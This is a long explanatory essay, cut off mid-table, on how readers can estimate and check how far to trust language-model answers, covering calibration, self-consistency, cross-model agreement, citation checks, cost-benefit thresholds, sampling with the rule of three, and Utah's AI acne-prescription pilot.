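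If a model scores 80% in a field, the odds that one of its answers is right are 4 to 1. If right answers pass a check 90% of the time and wrong ones pass 45% of the time, an answer that passes has double those odds, 8 to 1, or about an 89% chance of being right.

### Asking how sure the model is

The easiest check is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers test these estimates by counting how many of a large set of answers are right. If a model rates each of 200 answers as 80% likely to be right, about 160 of them should be right.

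*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and underconfident on easy science questions. The researchers also had them guess the age at which a person would die and estimate the probability that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within a year, the models' estimate was 34%, but the true probability, based on life tables, was just under 10%.

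A model's stated 90% confidence is least reliable on hard questions, where the reader most needs it. Models that reason at length before answering were better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.04 on the lifespan questions, compared with 0.15 for the other models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found large differences among fifteen models. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², with the outcome counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The smaller model was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and when recalling the exact words of well-known books.

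Five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. A model can score this badly and still be well calibrated, because the Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. For example, a model that always states 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25.

These tests compare kinds of task, while *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compares fields, using 33 models and 1,500 MMLU questions. The table shows how well the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

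| Group of subjects | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional (such as law, medicine, accounting) | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right and the reader sorts them into two piles by stated confidence. With an AUC of 0.75, the confident pile might be 92% right and the other 57%. With an AUC of 0.655, the figures would be closer to 88% and 68%. Both AUCs are higher than the 0.6 or so that readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments reached by reading the answers.

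The table is good news for the patient and the tenant, but a model whose confidence separates right legal answers from wrong ones could still report 95% when it should report 75%. The ranking is also an average over many models. Cacioli found that the profile of any single model was too unstable to use, so the tenant can't look up which model's confidence is most informative in law. The ranking may not hold in other tests either. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five models on three sets of questions, each more specialised than the last. Accuracy fell as the questions became more specialised, but confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well on all three sets.

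A model's stated confidence is somewhat informative even on problems at the limit of what it can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. It then tried 87 of them. Its probabilities distinguished the conjectures it settled from those it didn't with an AUC of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

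The reader should ask for the model's confidence figure after it has answered. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after the answer was generally better than confidence stated before it. The gain was largest for logic and mathematics and smallest for factual recall, which most questions about rules and medicines require.

### Inviting the model to abstain

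A reader can also tell the model that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on GPT-5 mini using PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts. The share of questions the model answered fell from 97% to 29%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 22%. Per hundred questions, wrong answers fell from 52 to 6, but right answers also fell, from 45 to 23.

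A reader who cannot check the answers may well accept that exchange, but the effect varies widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's share of wrong answers fell only from 44% to 32%. A small Llama model declined almost every question, which makes inviting it to decline useless.

Asking for a confidence figure as well made the models less likely to refuse indiscriminately. Zong and colleagues combined this request with a few principles about honesty and a scoring scale that gave one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know". GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points had almost no effect, but raising the reward for abstaining made the answers given more reliable. So it probably helps more to tell a model that "I don't know" is a good answer than to warn it about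 mistakes.

### Asking again

The next check is to ask the same model the same question several times and compare the answers. Each attempt needs a fresh session, because a model may repeat an answer that is already in the conversation. Changing the wording slightly makes the test harder to pass by accident. Researchers call the degree of agreement self-consistency.

Asking the same question in different wordings is a useful check because a model with no firm basis for an answer tends to give different guesses. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked models from 2023 for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each request in 32 ways. GPT-4 was right 54% of the time overall, but 91% of the time when all 32 answers matched.

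The test doesn't catch errors that the model repeats, though. If the model learned a wrong date, or a deposit rule that has since changed, it will give the same wrong answer in every session. One of the weaker models gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people but was right about only one of them.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found many such errors on harder material. The study used 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question, and ran a smaller check on Claude models. In the table, answers about birth dates count as consistent if all the answers to a question matched, and GPQA Diamond answers if at least 80% did. The last column shows how much consistency multiplied the odds of being right.

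| Model and questions | Right overall | Right when consistent | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, birth dates | 54% | 91% | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPQA | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, GPQA | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |

GPT-4.1 was consistent on 77% of the GPQA questions, so its consistency was of very little help in telling which answers were right. On 28% of the questions, every student who ran the model got a consistently wrong result. The Claude figures come from only 48 questions, some of the "errors" may be faults in the answer key, and current models do far better on GPQA, so the error rates don't apply to a model someone would use today. In both families, though, the most consistent model was not the most accurate, and that warning still applies.

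The reader learns more from a failed check than from a passed one. Getting 14, 21 and 30 days for the deposit in three sessions shows that the model is unreliable on that rule, while getting 21 days in all three is weaker evidence that it is reliable.

### Asking a second model

A different model may not share the first one's mistake. To see what its agreement is worth, let *p* be the first model's reliability, *s* the chance that the second agrees when the first is right, and *r* the chance that the second repeats the first's error. The two models can agree in two ways. Either the first is right and the second agrees, which has probability *p* × *s*, or the first is wrong and the second gives the same wrong answer, which has probability (1 − *p*) × *r*. The first case as a share of both is

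P(right | agreement) = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

The same reasoning gives the first model's chance of being right when the two disagree:

P(right | disagreement) = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

The table uses *p* = *s* = 0.8.

| Chance of repeating the error (*r*) | First model right if they agree | First model right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 47% |
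| 0.3 | 91% | 53% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% |

If two models were independent, we might expect an *r* of 0.02, because the second model would be wrong a fifth of the time and would give the same wrong answer as the first in perhaps one in ten of those cases. Real models are much further down the table.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

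The 60% is the chance that the second model, when it also fails, fails in the same way. Multiplying this by the chance that the second model also fails gives *r*. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, *r* is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

Newer measurements suggest similar or higher values. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which would put *r* at about 0.43 under the same assumption. Judging by its usual accuracy, GPT-4.1 must have missed about 24 of the 46 questions in Ding's smaller check. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each repeated ten of those errors (*r* of roughly 0.4), and Claude Opus 4.7 repeated six (roughly 0.25). When two models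 shared an error, both tended to make it very consistently. A wrong answer that stays the same across several fresh sessions is therefore more likely than usual to be one that a second model would also give.

All these tests are multiple choice, which limits the number of possible wrong answers. The tenant's question can be answered with any number of days, which gives models more ways to disagree, so *r* could be lower. It could also be higher if both models learned the rule from the same outdated page.

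Adding more models helps less than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten models judge the same material and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The correlation was even higher among the most accurate models. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of all fifteen models was right 84% of the time, while the best model alone was right 91% of the time. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a reader can't tell which one. Someone with access to a clearly better model should use it instead of polling several weaker ones.

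Models can also agree with one another more than with experts when the question calls for judgment. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose what was going wrong for students in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human experts.

The second model should get the original question with all the same facts, but not the first model's answer, which it might just accept. If the two models disagree, the first answer has about even odds of being correct, according to the table, and the reader should rely on neither answer until something else settles the question.

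### Following the citations

A citation can give the reader evidence from outside the models, which repeating the question or asking a second model cannot. This only works if the reader opens the citation and checks whether the source exists, supports the claim, and has any authority on the subject.

When a model uses current search tools, the sources it cites usually exist. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports written by 14 models, and more than 94% of the links worked for 12 of those models. The linked pages were also mostly on the right subject, but they could fail to support the specific claims nearly half the time.

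*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives an example in which a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum cites a calculus textbook. The link works and the book covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums. Someone who knows no calculus could catch the error by comparing "finite" in the claim with "infinite" on the page.

Rates of failure differ by field and by how strictly researchers count:

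- **Medicine, 2025.** Wu and colleagues, whose work *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises, found that 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements had no support.
- **Clinical questions, 2026.** *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) required models to back each claim with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37% of its claims. When another model searched the passages Opus had read, the share with full support rose to 85%.
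- **Law, 2026.** Manrique and colleagues classified 5,140 citations of Colombian legal provisions, which the models had produced from memory. 53% were correct, 45% pointed to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and under 2% were invented. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 90% right, and the worst 23%.

Checking only that a cited provision exists is a poor test, because nearly all the bad citations in the legal figures would pass it. A failed citation leaves a claim unconfirmed but doesn't prove it false. The clinical figures show that the support may be a few paragraphs away, so the reader should search the rest of the document.

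A summary can also go beyond its source. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper about poetry workshops and environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper had nothing to do with memory, and Illingworth noticed the error only because the paper was their own. With newer models, Illingworth more often sees a real correlation reported as a cause, or a limitation presented as a finding.

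Illingworth suggests asking the model to give a source for every factual statement, quote the exact sentence that supports it, and mark anything it can't source as unverified. The reader then searches the source for that sentence, which takes about two minutes. The model can invent quotations too, so the request helps only if the reader opens the source and checks.

A source's authority is harder to judge, and the rates above don't cover it. A page can state a deposit rule accurately but still be the wrong source, because it describes another state's law, an older version of the statute, or a letting agent's opinion. The tenant can check which state the page covers, its date and who published it, and can go to the legislature's site instead of using the model's link. In the Colombian test, four of the ten hardest written questions were about which article of a 2022 law covered some point,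 so exact references to recent law are among the things most worth looking up.

People don't always act on the results of this check. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers a tool that marked which of a model's claims lacked support in the papers it drew on. The researchers trusted the model less but kept about as much of its text as before, partly because checking was tiring and time was short. It may help to decide before reading an answer that you will leave unsupported claims out of anything you write from it, such as a letter to a landlord.

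### Testing a consequence

Some answers imply something the reader can observe or calculate. A tenant told that the landlord's 21 days ran out on 24 March can count from the day they moved out. If they are told that the legislature changed the rule in 2024, the current text of the statute should carry a note of the amendment. Someone who gets a spreadsheet formula can try it on three rows they have worked out by hand.

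Such a test is more useful when a wrong answer would rarely pass it. Counting the days catches an arithmetic mistake, but it can't show that the period is 21 days, because a model with the wrong rule could still count correctly. The amendment note is a better test of the model's account of the law, since an invented amendment would probably have no note. For code, a test on ordinary inputs will miss a fault that appears only when a cell is blank or a date falls in a leap year, so the test needs to include the unusual cases that matter to the reader.

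The reader should choose the test before asking the model how to check its answer. A model that has misunderstood the problem may suggest a test that its own answer is bound to pass.

In medicine, the consequences of acting on an answer are often too slow or too dangerous to use as a check. A patient on lithium shouldn't take ibuprofen to find out whether it raises lithium levels, and looking in the leaflet instead is another source check.

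### Having two models argue

When the reader can't find a source that settles the question, they can ask one model to defend the answer and another to attack it. This could help if false claims are easier to expose than to defend, because a reader who couldn't have found a flaw may still recognise it once the second model points it out.

Early experiments with people as judges were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one written argument for each of two answers (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). The arguments did not make people more accurate, but well-chosen extracts from the text did.

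Longer debates produced better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges who had not read a story questioned people who had. The judges reached the right answer 84% of the time when two of these people debated, and 74% when only one argued, for an answer that was wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

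Both successes depended on conditions that the tenant may not have. The debaters could quote the story, the judges could trust that the quotations were real, and one of the two sides always had the right answer. If one model argues for 14 days and another for 21 when the law sets 30, whichever model wins the debate will be wrong.

The benefit is smaller when there is no text to quote from. In Palod and colleagues' figures for people who saw arguments on both sides, being convinced by an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 68 ÷ 47, or about 1.4. That raises an 80% chance of being right to 85%, but the reader has to read two arguments they only half understand.

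A debate may be more useful for finding out what to look up. A model told to argue that the tenant isn't owed the deposit yet might point out that the period starts only when the landlord has a forwarding address. The tenant can't judge that legal point, but can search the statute for the word "address".

### One question from start to finish

Suppose the tenant asks how long the landlord has to return the deposit, and the model says 21 days. The tenant's adjusted score for such questions is 80%. The chances in the table are illustrative, chosen to be consistent with the studies above. The column for wrong answers takes into account the checks the answer has already passed, because an error that passes one check is more likely to pass the next.

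| Check | Result | Chance if right | Chance if wrong | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 80% |
| Ask for confidence, allowing "I don't know" | The model says 90% | 75% | 45% | 87% |
| Ask in three fresh sessions | 21 days each time | 90% | 60% | 91% |
| Ask another company's model | 21 days | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Find the current statute | It gives 21 days | 85% | 10% | 99% |

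The last row gives wrong answers a 10% chance of passing because the tenant might find a genuine statute that a local rule overrides. If the statute gave 30 days and clearly covered the tenant's kind of lease, the tenant should use that figure instead of the model's.

If the second model's answer had been 30 days, the probability would have dropped from 91% to 80%, erasing the gain from the first two checks. If its answer had matched, as in the table, the three checks inside the chat window would together have raised the probability by 14 points, from 80% to 94%. Opening the statute straight away would have raised it from 80% to 97%.

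The result of the quick checks also depends heavily on the guesses in the table. If wrong answers passed them 60%, 80% and 70% of the time instead of 45%, 60% and 50%, the tenant would be only 87% confident before opening the statute, but still 98% confident after.

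## Deciding how far to rely

A tenant who has raised the probability that an answer is right to 94% still has to decide whether to act on it, and that also depends on what they stand to gain or lose. A 94% chance is plenty for settling an argument with a flatmate but far too low for deciding whether two medicines are safe to take together.

### How likely an answer has to be

Let *G* be what the reader gains by acting on a right answer and *L* what they lose by acting on a wrong one, both compared with not acting at all. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it is worth, on average:

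*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Not acting is worth zero, so relying on the answer is better when

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

In other words, the loss can be at most the gain multiplied by *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), the odds that the answer is right.

| Chance the answer is right | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|
| 50% | Equal to the gain |
| 76% | 3 times the gain |
| 80% | 4 times |
| 93% | 13 times |
| 98% | 49 times |
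| 99% | 99 times |

On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 got 76% of its definite answers right and Gemini 4 Carbon got 93%. A reader relying on Gemini can therefore accept about four times as large a loss from a wrong answer as a reader relying on Claude.

A rough idea of the ratio is often enough. If the loss from a wrong answer would be about twice the gain from a right one, the reader can rely on either model. Towards the bottom of the table, small errors in the estimated probability matter much more. A reader who thinks an answer is 99% likely to be right, when it is really 97%, will accept losses of up to 99 times the gain when they should stop at 32 times. Few readers can tell 97% from 99%, even after adjusting the score and running checks. When so much is at stake, they do better to reduce the possible loss or ask someone who knows the field.

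The formula also counts every dollar equally, but a loss that would take the last of someone's savings should count for more than its face value.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a check costs *C*, in money or time, and catches a share *d* of wrong answers. The reader then suffers the loss only when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so relying after a check is worth

*pG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *C*

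This is better than relying without a check when

*C* < (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*

If a mistake would cost $2,000 and a check catches 90% of mistakes, the check is worth up to $126 when the answer is 93% likely to be right, and up to $432 when it is 76% likely.

This assumes that a caught error causes no further loss, because the reader drops the answer and is left as they were before asking. The value of a check rises by (1 − *p*) × *d* × *G* if it also supplies the right answer, and falls by *p* × *f* × *G* if it wrongly rejects a share *f* of right answers.

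The formula can also make a check look too valuable, because it compares checking with relying blindly. Someone who would otherwise not act at all should pay for a check only if the whole plan comes out ahead:

*C* < *pG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*

*Trusting AI*, a blog post, recommends a rule of thumb that needs no arithmetic, which is to trust AI output when a mistake is recoverable or when you can inspect the work first. Asking a model to pick a good-value wine from a photographed list meets both conditions, while letting it invest a whole retirement fund unsupervised meets neither. In the terms used here, a recoverable mistake has a small *L*, and work you can inspect has a low *C* and a high *d*. The rule leaves out *p*, so it gives no reason to prefer a model that is right 93% of the time to one that is right 76% of the time.

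### Three decisions

A model railway builder asks what colour a small company painted its goods wagons in 1910. AA-Omniscience tests obscure facts like this one, so the 76% and 93% need little adjustment. A right answer saves an evening of searching through old photographs. If repainting one wagon after a wrong answer takes half an evening, the loss is half the gain. The answer then only has to be 33% likely to be right, so the builder should use it and start painting.

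If the builder has forty wagons to paint, a mistake wastes twenty evenings and the threshold rises to 95%. Neither model reaches it, so the evening with the photographs is worthwhile. Or the builder could paint one wagon, post a picture on a forum for people who know the company, and see whether anyone points out a mistake.

More is at stake in the tenant's question about a contract. Suppose the model says a clause in the lease lets the tenant leave after six months. Moving to a cheaper flat would save $1,200, but if the model has misread the clause, the tenant will owe $6,000 in rent on a flat they have left. The chance that the answer is right would have to be above the threshold of 6,000 ÷ 7,200, or 83%, and the tenant puts it at 80%. Relying on the answer would therefore lose the tenant $240 on average.

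A housing lawyer who charges $150 to read the clause, and catches 90% of such mistakes, changes the result:

0.8 × $1,200 − 0.2 × 0.1 × $6,000 − $150 = $690

A check is worth at most $840 to the tenant, although the first formula for its value gives $1,080. Above $840, the tenant would do better to stay in the flat, which costs nothing. The tenant could also email the landlord to ask for written confirmation that the lease can end on that date. A clear yes would remove most of the risk.

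The third decision is for the patient who takes lithium and wants something for a sore back. If the model says a particular painkiller is safe, taking it brings a few days of relief if the answer is right, but could put the patient in hospital if it is wrong. If the patient counts a hospital stay as 1,000 times worse than the relief is good, and one wrong answer in ten would lead to a stay, then *L* averages 100 times *G* and the threshold is 99%. Even the better model fell to about 86%, below the threshold, after allowing for facts the patient might forget to mention.

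If the relief counts as one unit, relying on the model alone is worth 0.86 − 0.14 × 100, or about −13. If the patient phones a pharmacist who would catch 99% of the wrong answers, relying on the model is worth 0.86 − 0.14 × 0.01 × 100, or 0.72, minus the trouble of phoning. The numbers are guesses, but the patient would still need to phone even if they were quite different.

The threshold also depends on the model's answer. If the answer is to avoid the painkiller, a patient who follows it risks only a few more days of back pain and may avoid a hospital stay, so the threshold falls to about 1%. It therefore makes sense to avoid a drug on the advice of a model too unreliable to justify taking one, as long as going without the drug is safe. Advice to stop taking the lithium would need as much checking as advice to start a new drug, because stopping can bring on a relapse.

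### When the rare errors are the severe ones

The patient's *L* was an average over harmless and dangerous mistakes, and two models with the same error rate can have very different averages. The expected harm from a model's answers is

Σ (chance of each kind of error × the loss it causes)

Suppose model A makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, all mild, while model B makes 20, of which 15 are mild and 5 severe. If a mild error counts as 1 unit of harm and a severe error as 24, A's errors total 50 units and B's total 135. B therefore does nearly three times as much harm as A, even though it is right 98% of the time and A is right 95% of the time.

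The weight of 24 comes from NOHARM, a medical benchmark that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built to measure harm instead of knowledge (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025, since updated with 2026 results). Its 100 cases come from real questions that Stanford physicians sent to specialists electronically, with details disguised to protect the patients. For each case, three physicians rated every plausible action, such as ordering a scan or starting an antibiotic, from 1 to 9. Leaving out a strongly appropriate action counted as an error, as did recommending a harmful one, and an error was severe only if all three raters agreed. The researchers chose the weights (1 for mild, 8 for moderate, 24 for severe) because these values gave stable rankings of the models, so the weights don't measure how much patients suffer.

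Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. A reader who judges an answer one claim at a time can miss them. Every sentence about aspirin and lithium may be true, but if the reply doesn't mention the danger of combining aspirin with the patient's blood thinner, following it could still cause a bleed. Reliability when answering, as calculated for short factual questions, doesn't cover omissions like this.

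The grading was strict, since an action that a reply implied but didn't state often counted as missing. Other evidence suggests the problem isn't confined to this test. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot responses to real patient questions unsafe. If unsafe answers occur independently, someone who asks ten such questions has a 40% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer if the rate is 5%, and a 75% chance if it is 13%.

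### Compared with what?

So far the alternative to relying on the model has been to do nothing, but most people have other options. They can guess, search the web, or ask a professional, who may also be wrong. If the alternative is right with probability *q* and costs *K* more than asking the model, it is the better choice when

*K* < (*q* − *p*) × (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a doctor would be right 95% of the time and the model 90%. For a minor complaint where *G* and *L* add up to $500, the doctor's advice is worth only $25 more than the model's. A $150 visit makes sense once *G* and *L* total $3,000. If the alternative is a guess or a hurried web search, *q* may be lower than *p*, and the model is then the better choice even if the alternative is free. But people in the Oxford trial who used their ordinary sources chose a course of action about as well as people with a model, so searching is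 not necessarily worse.

Wu and colleagues also measured how professionals do on the cases they gave the models. In April 2026 they had 101 generalist physicians in the United States write management plans for six cases each. For two of the cases the physicians could use the web and reference works but no AI, for two they could consult GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The plans went through the same grading as the models' answers. The main score combined precision, the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the plan included, both weighted by severity:

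score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Physicians did better with AI than without it, but those who used it scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had adopted all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model's, because the physicians and the model tended to miss different things.

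This is good evidence that a leading model with a full account of the case can match or beat a generalist at listing what should happen next, but weaker evidence about a patient's choice between a model and a doctor. A physician had written up each case, and patients often leave out what a physician would include. A generalist had also found each question hard enough to send to a specialist, so the doctors might have compared better on routine complaints. Language models had proposed the actions that the specialists rated, which could have favoured the models by leaving out ideas only a person would have. A doctor can also examine the patient and change the plan a week later.

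However, the study also gives a strong reason not to rely on models too little. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing in every case would create a potential for severe harm in 37% of them, a higher rate than for any model they tested. A patient who faces a three-month wait for a specialist and has no other doctor to ask is closer to that situation than to a choice between a model and an expert. If the patient ignores the model because it makes a severe error in, say, 5% of cases, they may be accepting a much larger risk. On this evidence, the safest course is to use both the model and a doctor when possible, by taking the model's suggestions to the appointment and asking about any the doctor hasn't raised.

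Relying too little on answers is also harmful in small matters. If an answer is 93% likely to be right, and acting on a wrong answer would lose twice what acting on a right one would gain, then refusing to act gives up an average of 0.93 − 0.07 × 2, or 79% of that gain. People notice this less than they would a mistake, because unnecessary checking looks prudent.

### Buying an expert's time

Someone with one important question should have an expert check the answer. Someone who asks many questions of the same kind can learn more by having an expert check a random sample of the answers, because the result also applies to the answers the expert never sees.

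Suppose a tenants' association has used a model to draft 600 replies to members, and can afford ten hours of a lawyer's time. At ten minutes a reply, the lawyer can check 60. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen replies are all right is (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. The highest error rate that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *e*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

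or *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for side effects in small medical trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *e* is close to 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation, the rule of three, for samples of more than 30. If the lawyer finds no errors in 60 replies, the association can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. One error would raise the limit to about 8%, and two to about 10%.

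Combining the rule with the reliance threshold shows how many clean checks a decision needs. Relying pays when the error rate is below *G* ÷ (*L* + *G*), so the sample should be at least

*n* = 3 × (*L* + *G*) ÷ *G*

A loss 13 times the gain requires 42 clean checks, a loss 99 times the gain requires 300, and a loss 1,000 times the gain requires about 3,000. The association could therefore check a sample of its replies about repainting or notice periods, but should have the lawyer read every reply to a member who faces eviction.

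The sample has to be random. If the association sends the lawyer the 60 replies that look most doubtful, the result describes only doubtful-looking replies, and readers are poor at picking out the wrong ones. The lawyer also has to be able to spot the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against treating "zero events detected" as proof of safety, and asks how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. If the lawyer catches only 80% of errors, checking 60 replies is as informative as checking 48 perfectly, so finding no errors puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 6%.

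### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample.

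The pilot starts with cases where *L* is small. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. If every disagreement were a mistake by the AI, the reliance formula at 96% would justify relying on it when the possible loss is up to 24 times the gain. A rash from the wrong cream is probably well within that limit, but a dangerous drug interaction would not be.

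*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Leib, 2026) lists the company's conditions for moving from one stage to the next: 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The separate condition for serious events is sensible because an agreement rate counts a disagreement about which cream to use the same as a disagreement about a danger. The table applies the rule of three to each stage, assuming the physicians find no dangerous prescriptions.

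| Stage | Prescriptions checked, at one per patient | Upper limit on dangerous prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3% |
| 101st to 500th patient | 400 | 0.75%, or 0.6% with the first stage included |
| Sampling | 100 a month, for example | 3% from one month, 0.33% from nine |

A clean first stage is fairly weak evidence. If 1% of the system's prescriptions were dangerous, it would still have a 37% chance of producing none in 100. Agreement of exactly 95% in the first 100 cases would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. If no patient is harmed in this stage, that shows the AI and the physicians are safe together, because the physicians can stop a bad prescription. For the AI alone, the stage can only measure how often physicians have to stop one.

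The second stage is the first to test what happens to patients when nobody intervenes beforehand. If 1% of prescriptions were dangerous, the chance of seeing none in 400 would be only 2%. The length of observation also matters, because Leib reports a minimum of eight weeks for the stage, and a patient who joins in the last week will have had little time to develop a side effect.

Accounts differ on some details. Lofton (2026) reports in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the second stage covers about 500 further patients, which would lower its limit from 0.75% to 0.6%. Leib describes the last stage as a 10% sample taken monthly rather than weekly, but the total number checked matters more to the calculation than the interval.

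Sampling in the last stage reliably catches common errors but often misses rare ones. If an update to the system made 5% of prescriptions wrong, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if two prescriptions among 1,000 were dangerous, a 10% sample would miss both 81% of the time. Leib reports that a physician also reviews every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes on to a clinician. The pilot's protection against rare errors comes mostly from this rule, which depends on patients reporting what goes wrong.

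The limits also apply to all the treatments together rather than to each one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule of three works for subgroups, using the number of patients in each. If only 20 of the first 100 patients received a particular cream, a clean record would put the limit for that cream at about 14%. An earlier Utah prescription-renewal pilot avoided this problem. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, enough to lower the limit for each class to 1.2%.

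The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla Health, forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm from the system's outputs, so patients bear less of the possible loss than they might otherwise. It also says the state is not endorsing the technology, so a patient shouldn't treat the permission to run the pilot as a finding that the system is safe. Evidence of safety has to come from the checked cases, and it applies only to the version of the system used in them. If Nolla Health replaced the model after the 500th patient, the 0.6% limit would apply only to the old one, and the count would have to start again.

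## What publishers should report, and whether it would help

Anyone can work out an upper limit on dangerous prescriptions in the Utah pilot, because the rules fix how many prescriptions a physician checks. Benchmark tables seldom give such counts for the questions people ask a chatbot, so readers have to work backwards from percentages. Publishers that already have the results could add the counts to their tables.

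### A table for the reader

The table below gives invented results for one model on a test of housing law. A note beside it would give the model's exact version, the test date, the effort setting, whether the model could search the web, and whether the instructions allowed "I don't know". A severe error here is one that could cost a tenant more than a month's rent.

| Kind of question | Example | Questions | Right | Wrong | Severe errors among the wrong | Unanswered |
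|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What is a sublease? | 500 | 470 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| National statutes | How much notice must a landlord give before raising the rent? | 500 | 400 | 25 | 3 | 75 |
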